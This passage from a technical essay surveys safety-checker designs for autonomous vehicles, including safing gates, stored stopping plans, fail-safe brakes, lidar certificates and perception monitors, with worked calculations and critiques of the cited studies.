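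A gate's model of the vehicle uses trigonometry and has limited accuracy, so the gate needs margins wide enough that a rounding error cannot make it miss a post. The gate also has to send nothing when its own hardware fails, which a single processor cannot guarantee. Koopman and Wagner point out in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, a short paper on computer-controlled transport, that many faults make a computer give wrong answers instead of crashing. Cosmic rays alone cause such faults far more often than a safety-critical system can tolerate. A gate therefore needs at least two processors that compare their results and send nothing if they disagree.

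The patent splits the work into two stages, each with its own pair of channels and gates. The planning stage produces a list of positions for the vehicle to pass through, and the execution stage turns them into speeds and curves, so each gate has only one kind of output to check.

### Finding a place to stop

Whenever the map or the vehicle's state changes, the safing planner starts a new search:

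1. Brake as hard as possible and stop at the side of the road.
2. If there is no safe path to the roadside, look for a safe stop that departs as little as possible from the path the vehicle was already following.
3. If there is none, allow a larger change of heading and search again.
4. Continue until a safe path turns up or the steering reaches its limit.

In the patent's example, a vehicle has planned a path to the left of a large tree when the tree falls across that path. The safing planner generates three emergency paths. The vehicle takes the one that stops short of the trunk if it can. If it is too large to stop in that distance, it turns more sharply left. Turning right would be harder because the vehicle has already begun to turn left, and the fallen tree blocks the remaining path anyway.

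The safing plan must end with the vehicle at rest. Koopman and colleagues explain why with the example of a vehicle that swerves past a tree and finishes the manoeuvre at its original speed. It misses the tree but ends up too close to a boulder that was out of sensor range when the swerve began.

Suppose the vehicle travels at 15 m/s and its sensors reach 40 m. The swerve takes two seconds and covers 30 m. A boulder lies 45 m from where the swerve begins, so it is 15 m away when the swerve ends, but the vehicle needs 24.8 m to stop. Working sensors would have detected the boulder during the swerve, but the fault that started the safing mission may have disabled the sensors or the planner that responds to them.

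A path that ends at rest within 40 m crosses only ground that the sensors covered when the planner chose it. The 40 m limit also keeps the search small enough to finish in time, but it restricts the vehicle's speed. With a 0.4-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle whose sensors reach 40 m can travel at no more than 19.6 m/s (71 km/h).

Ending the mission at rest does not protect against moving obstacles. The gates treat a path as safe if it meets no obstacle on the map, but a cyclist can ride into the path after the map's last update. The builder can allow for this by enlarging each moving obstacle on the map to cover the area it could reach before the vehicle stops.

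### Storing the plan and rechecking it

Since the safing planner may fail at any time, the vehicle cannot depend on it for a plan at the moment of need. The safing gate therefore stores the last plan that passed its checks:

```
each cycle:
    if safe(new_plan, map, state):
        stored = new_plan
    if safe(stored, map, state) and stored is recent:
        output = stored
    else:
        output = nothing
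```

The gate has to recheck the stored plan because it may be out of date. Someone may have stepped into the planned path, or the vehicle may have moved too far from the point where the plan begins.

If the safing planner cannot find a new plan, the vehicle starts carrying out the stored one, even if the primary planner is working perfectly. It does so because, according to Koopman and colleagues, travelling without an emergency option is "inherently unsafe". Under the recoverability rule, the vehicle has to act on its last good plan while that plan still works. The drawback is that the vehicle stops unnecessarily whenever the search fails for a harmless reason, such as a burst of sensor noise that briefly fills the map with obstacles.

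### Limits on the primary planner

A stored stopping path helps only if the vehicle can still follow it. The primary planner controls the vehicle until a fault occurs, and a sharp turn or sudden acceleration could make the stored path impossible to follow. The safing channel therefore sends the primary gate a set of limits, which the patent calls a permissive envelope. The primary gate blocks any command outside these limits, even if the command would not cause a collision.

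In the execution stage, the limits form a band around the speed and curve that the safing plan would command in the same cycle. A vehicle at 15 m/s whose safing plan brakes at 6 m/s² would be at 14.4 m/s after a 0.1-second cycle. If the band extends 1 m/s either way, the primary planner may command any speed from 13.4 to 15.4 m/s, so the vehicle can hold its speed or speed up slightly. The band for the curve works the same way and keeps the vehicle from turning away from the roadside where it is due to stop.

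The builder fixes the width of the band in advance and, for the scheme to be safe, must show that the vehicle can carry out the stored plan from every state the band allows. If it can, the gate can apply the recoverability rule with four comparisons, two for speed and two for the curve. The patent gives no method for calculating the width, so the builder needs the reachability analysis or the proofs described earlier.

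The safing planner sends the limits and may fail arbitrarily, so the safing gate has to check the limits as well as the plan. Otherwise a faulty planner could send limits so wide that they restrict nothing.

### The time window and the motion stop

A faulty safing planner could pass every check and still never stop the vehicle. Each plan might be short, avoid obstacles and end at rest, but the planner would replace it with another just before the vehicle reached the end. Checking the age of the plans would not reveal this fault because each plan would be new.

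The safing gate therefore starts a timer when the safing channel takes control. If the vehicle has not stopped when the timer expires, the gate stops sending output and the selector triggers the motion stop. The time limit must be long enough for the slowest legitimate stop. A vehicle that brakes gently from 25 m/s at 3 m/s² needs 8.3 seconds, so a limit of 10 seconds would leave some room for delay.

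Clocks also detect crashes. If a message has been missing for a few cycles, each component treats this as a failure, so it responds the same way whether a planner has crashed or a gate has rejected its plan.

Koopman and colleagues go through the parts one by one and describe what the vehicle does when each fails. Four of their cases show the range:

| Failure | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|
| The primary planner malfunctions | Follows a safing plan to the side of the road |
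| The safing planner malfunctions | Follows the last stored plan to the side of the road |
| The software that turns the primary plan into speeds and curves malfunctions | Follows safing plans until the window expires, then makes a motion stop |
| The safing gate in the execution stage crashes | Makes a motion stop, because both channels fall silent |

In the third row, the safing planner receives no notice of the failure and keeps sending plans. Koopman and colleagues point out that notifying it would allow a controlled stop. In the last row, the primary channel also stops sending output, because its gate no longer receives the limits it checks against. One failed gate can therefore leave a car standing in a live lane, although both of its planners work. The design meets the requirement behind these cases, that the vehicle hits no obstacle, but it does not guarantee a good place to stop.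 A builder who needs one after any single failure would have to duplicate the gates.

During trials, a third channel can carry temporary safety equipment. The patent suggests radio beacons that report the positions of test-site staff, so that the vehicle stops if it comes too close to them.

The patent gives better evidence for the design's logic than for its reliability. Its example uses a simulated vehicle with simulated sensors, and Koopman and colleagues report no failure rates. The gates and the selector run on ROS, whose successor sometimes behaved unexpectedly on Nesti's rover, so a commercial vehicle would need a more dependable platform for them. Both channels also use the same map, so no gate would catch an obstacle missing from it.

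### Why a few seconds make the fallback easier to trust

A short calculation shows how much the fallback gains from a mission of only a few seconds. If faults occur at random at a rate *λ* per hour, the probability of a fault during a mission of *t* hours is

*p* = 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup> ≈ *λt*

If the fallback's hardware fails on average once in 10,000 hours (*λ* = 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour), the probability that it fails during a 10-second mission is 2.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. For an airliner's three-hour diversion, the probability is 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, about a thousand times higher.

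But the fallback can also fail before anyone needs it. Engineers call this a dormant fault, because it goes undetected until the next test or emergency. If faults occur at a rate of *λ* per hour and the car tests its fallback every *T* hours, the average probability that the fallback is already broken when an emergency comes is *λT*/2, since a fault is equally likely to have occurred at any time since the last test.

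| How the fallback fails | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| During a 10-second mission | 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10/3,600 | 2.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| During a three-hour diversion | 10<sup>−4</sup> × 3 | 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Before the mission, with a test every 10 hours | 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10/2 | 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Before the mission, with a test every second | 10<sup>−4</sup> × (1/3,600)/2 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |

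If a car has a 10-second mission and tests its fallback every 10 hours, the fallback is 1,800 times more likely to be broken already than to break during the mission. Shortening the mission would then barely reduce the total risk. With a test every second, dormant faults add only 5% to the risk of the fallback breaking during the mission. The two risks are equal when the time between tests is twice the length of the mission, whatever the value of *λ*, so this car should test its fallback at least every 20 seconds.

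These tests have to find nearly every fault. If the one-second test misses 1% of faults, and these are found only by an inspection every 10 hours, the missed faults contribute 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is again 18 times the risk of the mission. A self-test can easily check a processor or a battery's voltage, but a car cannot brake to a standstill on the motorway to test its emergency brakes. If the fallback uses the ordinary brakes, each normal stop tests them, but only up to ordinary braking strength. A separate emergency brake needs its own test, for example before each journey.

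The two-channel design tests its safing planner continuously, because the planner has to produce an acceptable plan every cycle. If the planner fails to produce one, the vehicle detects the fault within a few cycles and can still use the stored plan.

The risk also depends on how often the car needs its fallback. Koopman and Wagner give about 10<sup>−7</sup> fatal accidents per hour as a typical limit for single-vehicle crashes. If the primary channel fails once in 1,000 hours and every failed safing mission kills someone, testing the fallback every 10 hours gives 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour, five times the limit. Testing it every second gives 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, far below the limit. But if the learned controller needs the fallback once an hour, the rate rises to 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, three times the limit, even with testing every second.

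The arithmetic covers random faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a memory bit flipped by a cosmic ray, but not design faults. A gate with a programming error that appears only in tunnels will make the same error in every tunnel, however short the mission, and a self-test on the open road will not find it. The arithmetic also holds only if the fault in the primary channel leaves the safing channel intact. If one primary failure in a thousand also cuts the fallback's power, that alone gives a probability of 10<sup>−3</sup>, higher than any in the table.

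Kodiak AI develops driverless long-haul trucks. According to Duvallet in *Fallback*, a post on the company's website, each truck always has a stopping manoeuvre ready, because after a fault it is too late to work one out. Software continuously monitors more than 1,000 safety-critical components, including tyre pressure, wiring, sensors and the driving software. When it detects a fault, such as a cut sensor cable, the controller switches to the prepared manoeuvre. The controller runs on a purpose-built safety computer, and each truck is to have two of these. The company tests the fallback in simulation, and on a track by injecting faults on curves and near objects.

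This is the right approach to dormant faults, but the post is promotional and nobody outside the company has confirmed its claims. Duvallet does not report what share of faults the monitoring detects, how often trucks have used the fallback on the road, or how many of those stops ended well. The number of monitored components is a poor substitute for these figures because, by the arithmetic above, an undetected 1% of faults can matter more than all the rest.

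### Proving that the vehicle switches correctly

The patent's selector has only three rules, but some vehicles need more complicated switching. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor for an Automated Vehicle* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experimental electric vehicle at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. The vehicle drives from one car park to another and has separate planners for car parks, roads and emergency stops. A program called the supervisor chooses which planner controls the vehicle.

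The supervisor calls the safe-stop planner if the GPS fails or if another planner cannot find a path. The safe-stop planner has a library of stopping paths that the team calculated in advance. It selects those that suit the vehicle's speed, removes any that would hit an obstacle, and picks the best remaining path based on where and when the vehicle would stop. If no path is left, the supervisor orders emergency braking.

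Krook and colleagues wrote seven requirements for the supervisor. For instance, the vehicle must always come to a stop in the end, and it may brake in an emergency only if the safe-stop planner has failed. To make the requirements precise, the team wrote them in temporal logic, which adds "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to the usual logical symbols. One of them is

□(SensorFailure → ◇(SafeStop ∨ EmergencyStop))

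This means that whenever a sensor fails, the vehicle must eventually make a safe stop or an emergency stop.

The team then used SPIN, a model checker that explores every sequence of events a model allows and reports any that break a requirement. It found no violations. The seven proofs took 247 seconds in total, and the hardest covered 127 million steps between states.

Krook and colleagues also used SPIN to check an eighth requirement, that the vehicle never reaches its destination, hoping it would be false. SPIN refuted it in 0.6 seconds by finding a run in which the vehicle arrives. This check was valuable because a supervisor that never lets the vehicle complete a journey could satisfy many safety requirements and still be useless.

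The formula above sets no deadline, because "eventually" allows any delay. A vehicle that drove on for an hour without GPS before stopping would satisfy it. A builder would still need a time window like the one in the patent, or a requirement that includes a clock. The formula also covers only sensor failures, although the written requirement applies to every error. Another of the seven requirements, that every run ends at the destination or in one of the two stops, largely fills this gap. Anyone judging such a proof should compare each formula with its written requirement, because SPIN checks only the formula.

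The proof also covers only the supervisor and assumes that the planners, the controller and the emergency brakes all behave as modelled. The team translated the supervisor into SPIN's language by hand and could have made a mistake. Most importantly, the proof shows that the supervisor calls the safe-stop planner at the right time, not that the planner will find a path. If it finds none, the vehicle brakes hard and will probably stop in a live lane. Krook and colleagues suggest storing emergency manoeuvres for this case, as the safing gate in the patent does.

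Krook and colleagues injected a GPS failure in a simulation and on the real vehicle, and both times the vehicle stopped beside the road. They write that the controller needs GPS to follow a path, but they do not explain how it followed the stopping path after the failure. If the real position data kept arriving during the test, the test showed that the vehicle could switch to the stopping path, but not that it could stop without GPS.

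### When the steering or the electricity fails

Krook and colleagues leave open how a vehicle can stop safely when the fault is in the steering or the brakes. A stored path is useless if the vehicle can no longer turn sharply enough to follow it.

*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) addresses severe faults of this kind, such as a failure of the power steering. Diagnostic software detects and locates the fault and estimates its type and size. A controller that steers by predicting the vehicle's motion uses this information to correct its model of the vehicle, so that it can choose a manoeuvre the damaged vehicle can carry out. Lodder and colleagues applied several tactics to a faulty vehicle in a line of cars under adaptive cruise control and found that the tactics could make the vehicle safer, though some took longer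 than others.

In the two-channel design, such a controller could serve as an untrusted safing planner. But the safing gate would also need the diagnosis, because a gate that still checked paths against full steering ability would approve paths the vehicle could not follow. The builder would then have to trust the diagnostic software as well as the gate.

A lightning strike or a deliberate electromagnetic pulse could disable all of a car's electronics at once, including both planners, the gates and the selector. Only mechanical and hydraulic parts would still work. Full braking is the obvious last resort, but the car behind may hit it, the wheels may lock because the anti-lock system has also lost power, or the car may stop on a railway crossing.

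In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues built a brake in Karlsruhe that adjusts its strength to the situation and needs no electricity after a failure. A tank holds hydraulic fluid under pressure, and a regular signal from the electronics keeps its valve shut. If the signal stops, the valve opens and the fluid applies the brakes. A second valve along the way regulates the pressure and stays in its last position when the power fails. While the electronics work, a planner resets the second valve at least four times a second, so the car always has a braking strength set for a failure in the next quarter of a second.

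The planner cannot know when in that interval the power might fail, and a later failure moves the stopping point further down the road. For each possible setting *a*, it therefore calculates the average risk over the interval Δ,

(1/Δ) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>Δ</sup> *P*(*a*, *t*) d*t*

where *P*(*a*, *t*) is the risk of the stop that would follow a failure at time *t*. It then chooses the setting with the lowest average. To predict the car's path, it assumes that a lock holds the steering wheel in its current position, so that the car follows a simple arc.

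The valve needs about 50 milliseconds to move, and a failure during that time leaves it between two settings. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a railway line, and part of it would be on the tracks if it stopped with its front between 23 and 31 m ahead. Braking at 5 m/s² stops it after 22.5 m, just short of the tracks. A moment later this setting would no longer be safe, so the planner changes to 2.5 m/s², which stops the car after 45 m, well past the tracks. But any setting between 4.9 and 3.6 m/s² would stop it on the tracks, and the valve spends about half of its movement in that range. If the power fails during the quarter of a second that includes this movement, there is a one in ten chance that the car stops on the tracks.

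Beyerer and colleagues remove this risk by adding another valve that switches to a fixed braking strength, such as full braking, while the regulating valve moves. Braking at 9 m/s², the car would stop after 12.5 m, before the line. In a simulated left turn, the planner used the added valve to change from a short stop to one that carried the car across two oncoming lanes, skipping the settings in between that would have left it in the way of traffic. With this valve, each plan took about 120 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

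The patent's motion stop could work this way. Its safing planner tries the hardest braking first, which suits a vehicle about to hit a tree but not one with a lorry close behind. Presetting the brakes would also mean that the last resort is not always a full emergency stop.

Once the electronics have failed, nothing can correct the car's path, so the method depends on how well the planner can predict that path. In 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h on a good surface, with the anti-lock system off, the stopping distance for a given speed and setting varied by less than 6 m. In 36 other stops, a driver held the steering wheel straight, and the car's sideways error after 80 m had a standard deviation of 0.77 m. Beyerer and colleagues conclude that the car stays within a German motorway lane for up to 80 m, but this is true only for errors within one standard deviation. If the errors are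 normally distributed, a wheel would cross the line in roughly three stops in ten.

The team calls the evaluation a proof of concept and does not estimate how many collisions the system would prevent. It tested the hydraulic brake on closed roads and the planner in simulation, but did not test the two together. It had not yet built the steering lock that the planner relies on.

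## Giving the checker a reliable view of the surroundings

Most of the calculations so far have used the distance to a worker, an obstacle or the car in front. In a fenced cell the checker doesn't need this distance, because the gate switch detects anyone who enters. A car or a delivery robot has to work out where people are from camera images and laser measurements, a task called perception. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, a checker that relies on it will permit a command that makes the car hit them, even though its arithmetic is correct.

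*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) raises the strongest technical objection to safety cages. It argues that perception in a driverless car is more complicated and error-prone than control. A Simplex design adds a simple fallback for the controller but not for perception, so the builder still has to trust the perception software, which typically includes large neural networks. Engineers use machine learning for perception because they cannot write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Without such a specification, they have nothing to verify the network against, and existing verification tools cannot handle networks this large.

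Jackson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, considered giving the checker its own, simpler perception system but rejected the idea.

### Three requirements for a checker

They set three requirements:

- **Verifiable:** the checker is small and simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the learned controller's command would be dangerous.
- **Sensitive:** it prevents harm in a wide range of typical conditions, and doesn't merely make a collision less severe.

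A simple checker can easily be sensitive but not tolerant, by never letting the car move, or tolerant but not sensitive, by never intervening. Jackson and colleagues argue that a checker needs sophisticated perception to be both, and is then probably too complicated to verify.

In their example, a lidar, which measures distances by bouncing laser beams off objects, detects nearby snowflakes as well as cars. A checker that treats every flake as an obstacle stops the car on an empty road, but one that ignores anything blocking only a small share of the beams may ignore a motorcycle. An algorithm that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles could avoid both mistakes, but the builder would have to verify it.

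Among existing systems, automatic emergency braking can act too late to prevent a collision, so it is not fully sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be both tolerant and sensitive when it uses the car's full perception system, which the builder then has to trust.

Jackson and colleagues do not prove that the three requirements always conflict, and the conflict matters less for some robots than for others. A slow warehouse robot can stop for a drifting plastic bag with little consequence, but a car that brakes hard for one on a motorway may be hit from behind.

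### Detecting an obstacle without identifying it

A checker can be much simpler if it only has to detect that something is in the way. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues describe a mobile factory robot that must not hit people. The robot compares its braking distance with the distance to whatever its laser detects, so it stops for a pallet as well as a person. They consider the same rule too cautious for a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle.

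Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) give another reason to separate detecting an obstacle from identifying it in *Synergistic Redundancy*. When a neural network does both at once, misidentifying an object can make it miss the object altogether. They cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In their earlier survey of the fatal crashes involving automated driving, failure to detect an obstacle was an established or suspected factor in every crash.

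Their checker uses Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that groups lidar points by their geometry. For the simulated lidar in their tests, the algorithm is certain to detect a stationary obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*, both in metres, if

*y* ≥ 0.037*x* − 0.034

A taller obstacle crosses more of the lidar's beams, so the algorithm can detect it from further away. This distance limits the vehicle's speed, just as a sensor's range does. Bansal and colleagues assume braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and a margin of 0.1 m, which gives a speed limit of 17.7 m/s for the back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high. The delay is optimistic, since the detector alone took up to 0.038 s in their measurements. The last column below uses the 0.4 s delay and 6 m/s² braking from the earlier vehicle example.

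| Obstacle | Height | Certain detection within | Speed limit, team's assumptions | Speed limit, slower braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.7 m | 46.9 m | 26.4 m/s | 21.4 m/s |
| Small child | 1.0 m | 27.9 m | 20.4 m/s | 16.0 m/s |
| Back of a saloon car | 0.75 m | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s | 13.7 m/s |
| Person lying in the road | 0.3 m | 9.0 m | 11.5 m/s | 8.2 m/s |

With this lidar and the slower braking, a car that has to stop for a person lying in the road can travel at no more than 30 km/h. A lidar with more beams would raise the limit.

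The formula also requires the obstacle to be too wide to fit between two beams and to be beyond the point where the lowest beam meets the ground. That point is about 6.7 m away for one typical lidar, so the car needs other sensors for anything closer. Each beam must also return from the first solid object it meets, which fog and smoke can prevent. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues cut the speed limit to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. A limit of 17.7 m/s then falls to 5.6 m/s in haze and 1.8 m/s, or walking pace, in dense fog. The checker therefore needs a trustworthy measurement of visibility, a problem they leave to other researchers.

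Even when all these conditions hold, the formula rules out only missed obstacles. The checker may still stop the car for a cardboard box or a cloud of spray, because keeping it verifiable makes it less tolerant of harmless objects.

### Making the learned controller supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose to keep all three properties by dividing the work differently, in a design called certified control. Software that checks evidence of a clear path can be simpler than software that finds that evidence, just as a safety gate can be simpler than the planner it checks. The learned controller therefore has to send a certificate with each command. The certificate contains the command, a selection of sensor readings and, if necessary, an explanation of how to interpret them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but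 cannot alter them.

For a car that wants to continue straight ahead, the process has four steps:

1. The lidar sends out its beams. A beam that comes back from a point shows that nothing blocked the straight line to that point.
2. The controller discards the points it attributes to snow, which have few other points near them.
3. It arranges the remaining points in rows that cover a rectangle the size of the lane's cross-section, and sends them as the certificate.
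4. The checker tests that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points reach all four edges of the rectangle, and that no gap between neighbouring points is too large.

If the certificate passes, the lane within the stopping distance cannot contain an obstacle that is both wider than the largest permitted horizontal gap and taller than the largest permitted vertical gap. Such an obstacle would have blocked at least one of the beams in the certificate.

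The checker can work without identifying snow. Snowflakes block scattered beams, and the remaining beams still cover the lane densely enough. A fallen branch blocks a group of neighbouring beams, so if the controller misclassifies it as snow and discards its points, the checker rejects the certificate because of the gap. The controller can cause the checker to make an error only by omitting points, and omitting too many makes the certificate fail.

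The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. When the road ahead was clear except for confetti, the checker accepted the certificates. When the team altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded the points on the cables, the checker rejected the certificate. These tests demonstrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it fails. The small car could not measure its speed accurately, so the checker always used the stopping distance for full speed.

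The checker was 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificates was 2,162. All but 98 of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the snow filter itself accounts for little of the difference. But a builder who put the filter inside the checker would have to trust the libraries too, and a filter based on machine learning would be far larger.

The team proved by hand that the code performs the three tests correctly. They then used Z3, an automated reasoning program, to confirm that passing the tests rules out an obstacle of the stated size, for certificates of up to 100 points. This two-part proof covers a slightly later version of the code than the one on the car. In the later version, the controller sorts the points before sending them, so the checker doesn't have to.

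A certificate can pass even when the road is dangerous, because a thin pole fits between the lidar points and a sloping bar may too. The vertical gaps are the more serious problem because the lidar's rows are fixed. Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain in *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the work, that the car's lidar has only sixteen rows but thousands of points in each. If neighbouring rows are 2 degrees apart, they are 0.87 m apart at a distance of 25 m, so a person lying in the road could fit between them.

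The rectangle also has to be in the right place. If the controller misjudges where the lane is, it may prove that the wrong piece of road is clear. Jackson and colleagues designed and tested separate certificates for lane markings, but did not formally verify them.

A builder would have to solve two more problems before using the lidar certificate on a public road. First, the certificate needs reflected beams, but on an open road a beam aimed level or slightly upwards may hit nothing within range, so the upper part of the rectangle would have no points. The checker could accept a signed report that no reflection arrived, but this is weaker evidence because a very dark surface may also return too little light. Second, a signature shows which sensor took a reading but not when, so each reading also needs a signed time to stop the controller from reusing an old one. Even a fresh certificate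 covers only one moment, so the builder still has to allow for how far people could move before the car stops.

A certificate can also fail when the road is clear if a bug keeps the controller from assembling good evidence. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed this way, but acknowledge that stopping is harder to justify when it is itself risky.

They also doubt that certified control suits a car driven by a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, because such a network outputs commands without any justification. This seems too pessimistic for the lidar certificate. The snow filter uses no machine learning, so a separate, untrusted program could assemble the evidence regardless of what system drove the car.

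### A second perception layer

Bansal and colleagues run the geometric detector in a separate safety layer alongside the main driving software. This layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the main software reports. If the main software has missed one that the car could hit, the layer applies the brakes. If the missed obstacle poses no immediate risk, the layer only informs the main software, which can then examine that area more closely.

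They tested the design in simulation with Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software. The car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 m away, in 800 runs for each configuration. In one configuration, the team injected faults so that the safety layer always treated the obstacle as missed. At starting speeds below 17.7 m/s, the results matched those of a car that braked from the first instant, the best that braking can achieve. Some runs must still have ended in a collision, because a car at 15 m/s cannot stop in 10 m. The test supports the speed limit, but only for a stationary obstacle, in a simulator, and with both layers running on the same computer.

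The layer checks what the main software has detected, not what it commands. If the main software detects a deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting a deer may be better than crashing into other vehicles, and their layer cannot plan a path that avoids both. As a result, the layer doesn't prevent collisions caused by bad planning. To prevent those too, a builder can feed the detector's distances into the recoverability rule, which blocks a dangerous command whether or not the main software has detected the obstacle.

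The separate layer can warn the main software earlier than certified control can, before the software has planned a path. But it can also stop the car needlessly when the main software has missed an obstacle and its planned path is still safe. A certificate avoids this because it concerns only the proposed action. Bansal and colleagues treat needless stops as a matter of performance, not safety, but the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan show that stops can do harm.

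*Synergistic Simplex* is designed to reduce these false stops. Its predecessor, Perception Simplex, braked for missed obstacles near the car even when they were in the next lane. In the newer design, the safety layer uses the lane markings that the learned controller detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

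Safety standards normally forbid a trusted component from relying on an untrusted one. *Synergistic Simplex* proves that such reliance is acceptable here under certain conditions. If the learned obstacle detector fails while lane detection works, the car is as safe as it was under the older design. The paper argues that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. The proof holds only if the safety layer uses nothing that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because otherwise one fault could disable both detectors.

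The proof doesn't cover cases where lane detection and obstacle detection fail at the same time. The added risk in these cases can be large under the team's own formula, although the team calls it marginal. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time if the safety layer doesn't act, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer 80% of the time. When both detectors fail, the probability of a crash is 10% with the older design, 46% with the newer one and 55% with no safety layer.

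Such double failures may not be rare. The team counts two functions as independent if neither uses the other's output, even if both rely on the same camera. In its main test, a single neural network, TransFuser++, detected both the lanes and the obstacles, so heavy rain on the camera could plausibly cause it to get both wrong.

In that test, the team made the network miss a parked obstacle in the simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each design:

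| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The borrowed lane markings removed most of the false stops without causing a collision, but the test consisted of only ten runs in good weather.

In the newer design, the safety layer can also send information the other way, to the learned controller. When it rejects a plan, it can send the missed obstacle's location and request a new plan before braking. TransFuser++ cannot accept such information, so the team tested this in another simulator with a different planner. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes in time. The team has not yet run the two exchanges together on one vehicle.

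The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. Allowing for every pedestrian who might step out would bring a city car almost to a standstill. A geometric detector cannot tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so it would have to make the same allowance for lamp posts, slowing the car further. This is still the largest gap in the geometric methods, because the most important obstacles to avoid are people, who move.

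### Detecting that perception has become unreliable

Geometric detectors and certificates give a guarantee if their assumptions hold. Other methods rely on the neural network for perception and try to detect when it is wrong. The evidence for most of these methods is a detection rate measured on test data, which may not hold in conditions missing from that data.

Ferreira and colleagues sort methods for checking a perception network by where they get their information. Some train the network to estimate its own uncertainty. Others examine the input image, the activity inside the network or the network's output, for instance to find an object that appears and disappears between video frames. A third group compares the output with data from a different sensor, such as a lidar, which works well for locating objects but not for classifying them.

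The survey finds that no method is clearly best. Researchers evaluate their methods in different ways and get conflicting results. When Ferreira and others tested several of them, some performed poorly despite good results in the original papers. A network's confidence score is unreliable because it is often high when the network is wrong. Methods that would measure uncertainty with provable accuracy are too slow for a robot to use while it moves.

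Many of these detectors look for input that differs from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network may handle an unusual scene correctly and fail on an ordinary one. At the time of the survey, the best image classifiers misclassified about 9% of images in ImageNet, a standard test whose images resemble the training data. A detector that responds only to unfamiliar images would catch few of those errors.

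*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, goes further than most work by connecting such a detector to a fallback and calculating how often the combination may fail. The example is a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Its 40,000 training images all came from clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into a run, the estimates immediately became poor, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 plotted runs.

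The fallback brakes the aircraft to a stop using only a trusted speed measurement, so it doesn't need the failed network. While the network still works, the main controller follows the recoverability rule, allowing for perception errors of up to 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading. In another of their simulations, a drone whose fallback is to land has to cross a busy road. It slows down before the road and crosses only once it has found a way to land safely on the far side.

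To detect failures, the team trained a second network to compress each image and then reconstruct it. Having learned from clear mornings, it reconstructs a rainy scene badly, and the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. The threshold for an alarm comes from experience:

1. Run the aircraft in varied weather, with accurate position data available for comparison.
2. In each run where the first network's error exceeds the permitted amount, record the anomaly score at that moment.
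3. On a later run, trigger the fallback unless the score is lower than nearly all the recorded ones.

With 99 recorded failures and a tolerance of 5%, for example, the alarm sounds when the score exceeds the five lowest. If *n* is the number of recorded failures and *δ* the tolerance, the probability of missing a failure is at most

*δ* + 1/(*n* + 1)

which is 6% in this example. The formula holds however bad the anomaly score is, but a bad score causes more false stops.

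Sinha and colleagues calibrated the detector on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of failures it missed stayed below the chosen limit at every setting, and with limits of 5% or more it raised almost no alarms in runs without a perception failure. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway in the runs they show, and more than 80% of those that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. This is a strong result for so little data. However, the method doesn't let the main controller resume once the fallback has taken over, and an aircraft stopped on a runway is safe only if nothing is about to land there.

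The guarantee is statistical and holds only if later runs come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs. If the team calibrates in rain and snow and the aircraft then meets blowing sand, the limit may no longer hold. The team must also recalibrate after changing the camera or retraining the network. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. The second network might therefore reconstruct an image well even when the first network misreads it.

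The formula also shows how much data a strong claim would need. Suppose a car's perception fails once in 1,000 hours and every undetected failure kills someone. To stay within the earlier limit of 10<sup>−7</sup> fatal accidents per hour, the detector can miss at most one failure in 10,000. To support that claim with this method, the builder would need at least 9,999 recorded failures, all from conditions that match the car's later use. The method is therefore much better suited to reducing a moderate risk than to proving that a serious one is negligible.

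### Comparing several perception systems

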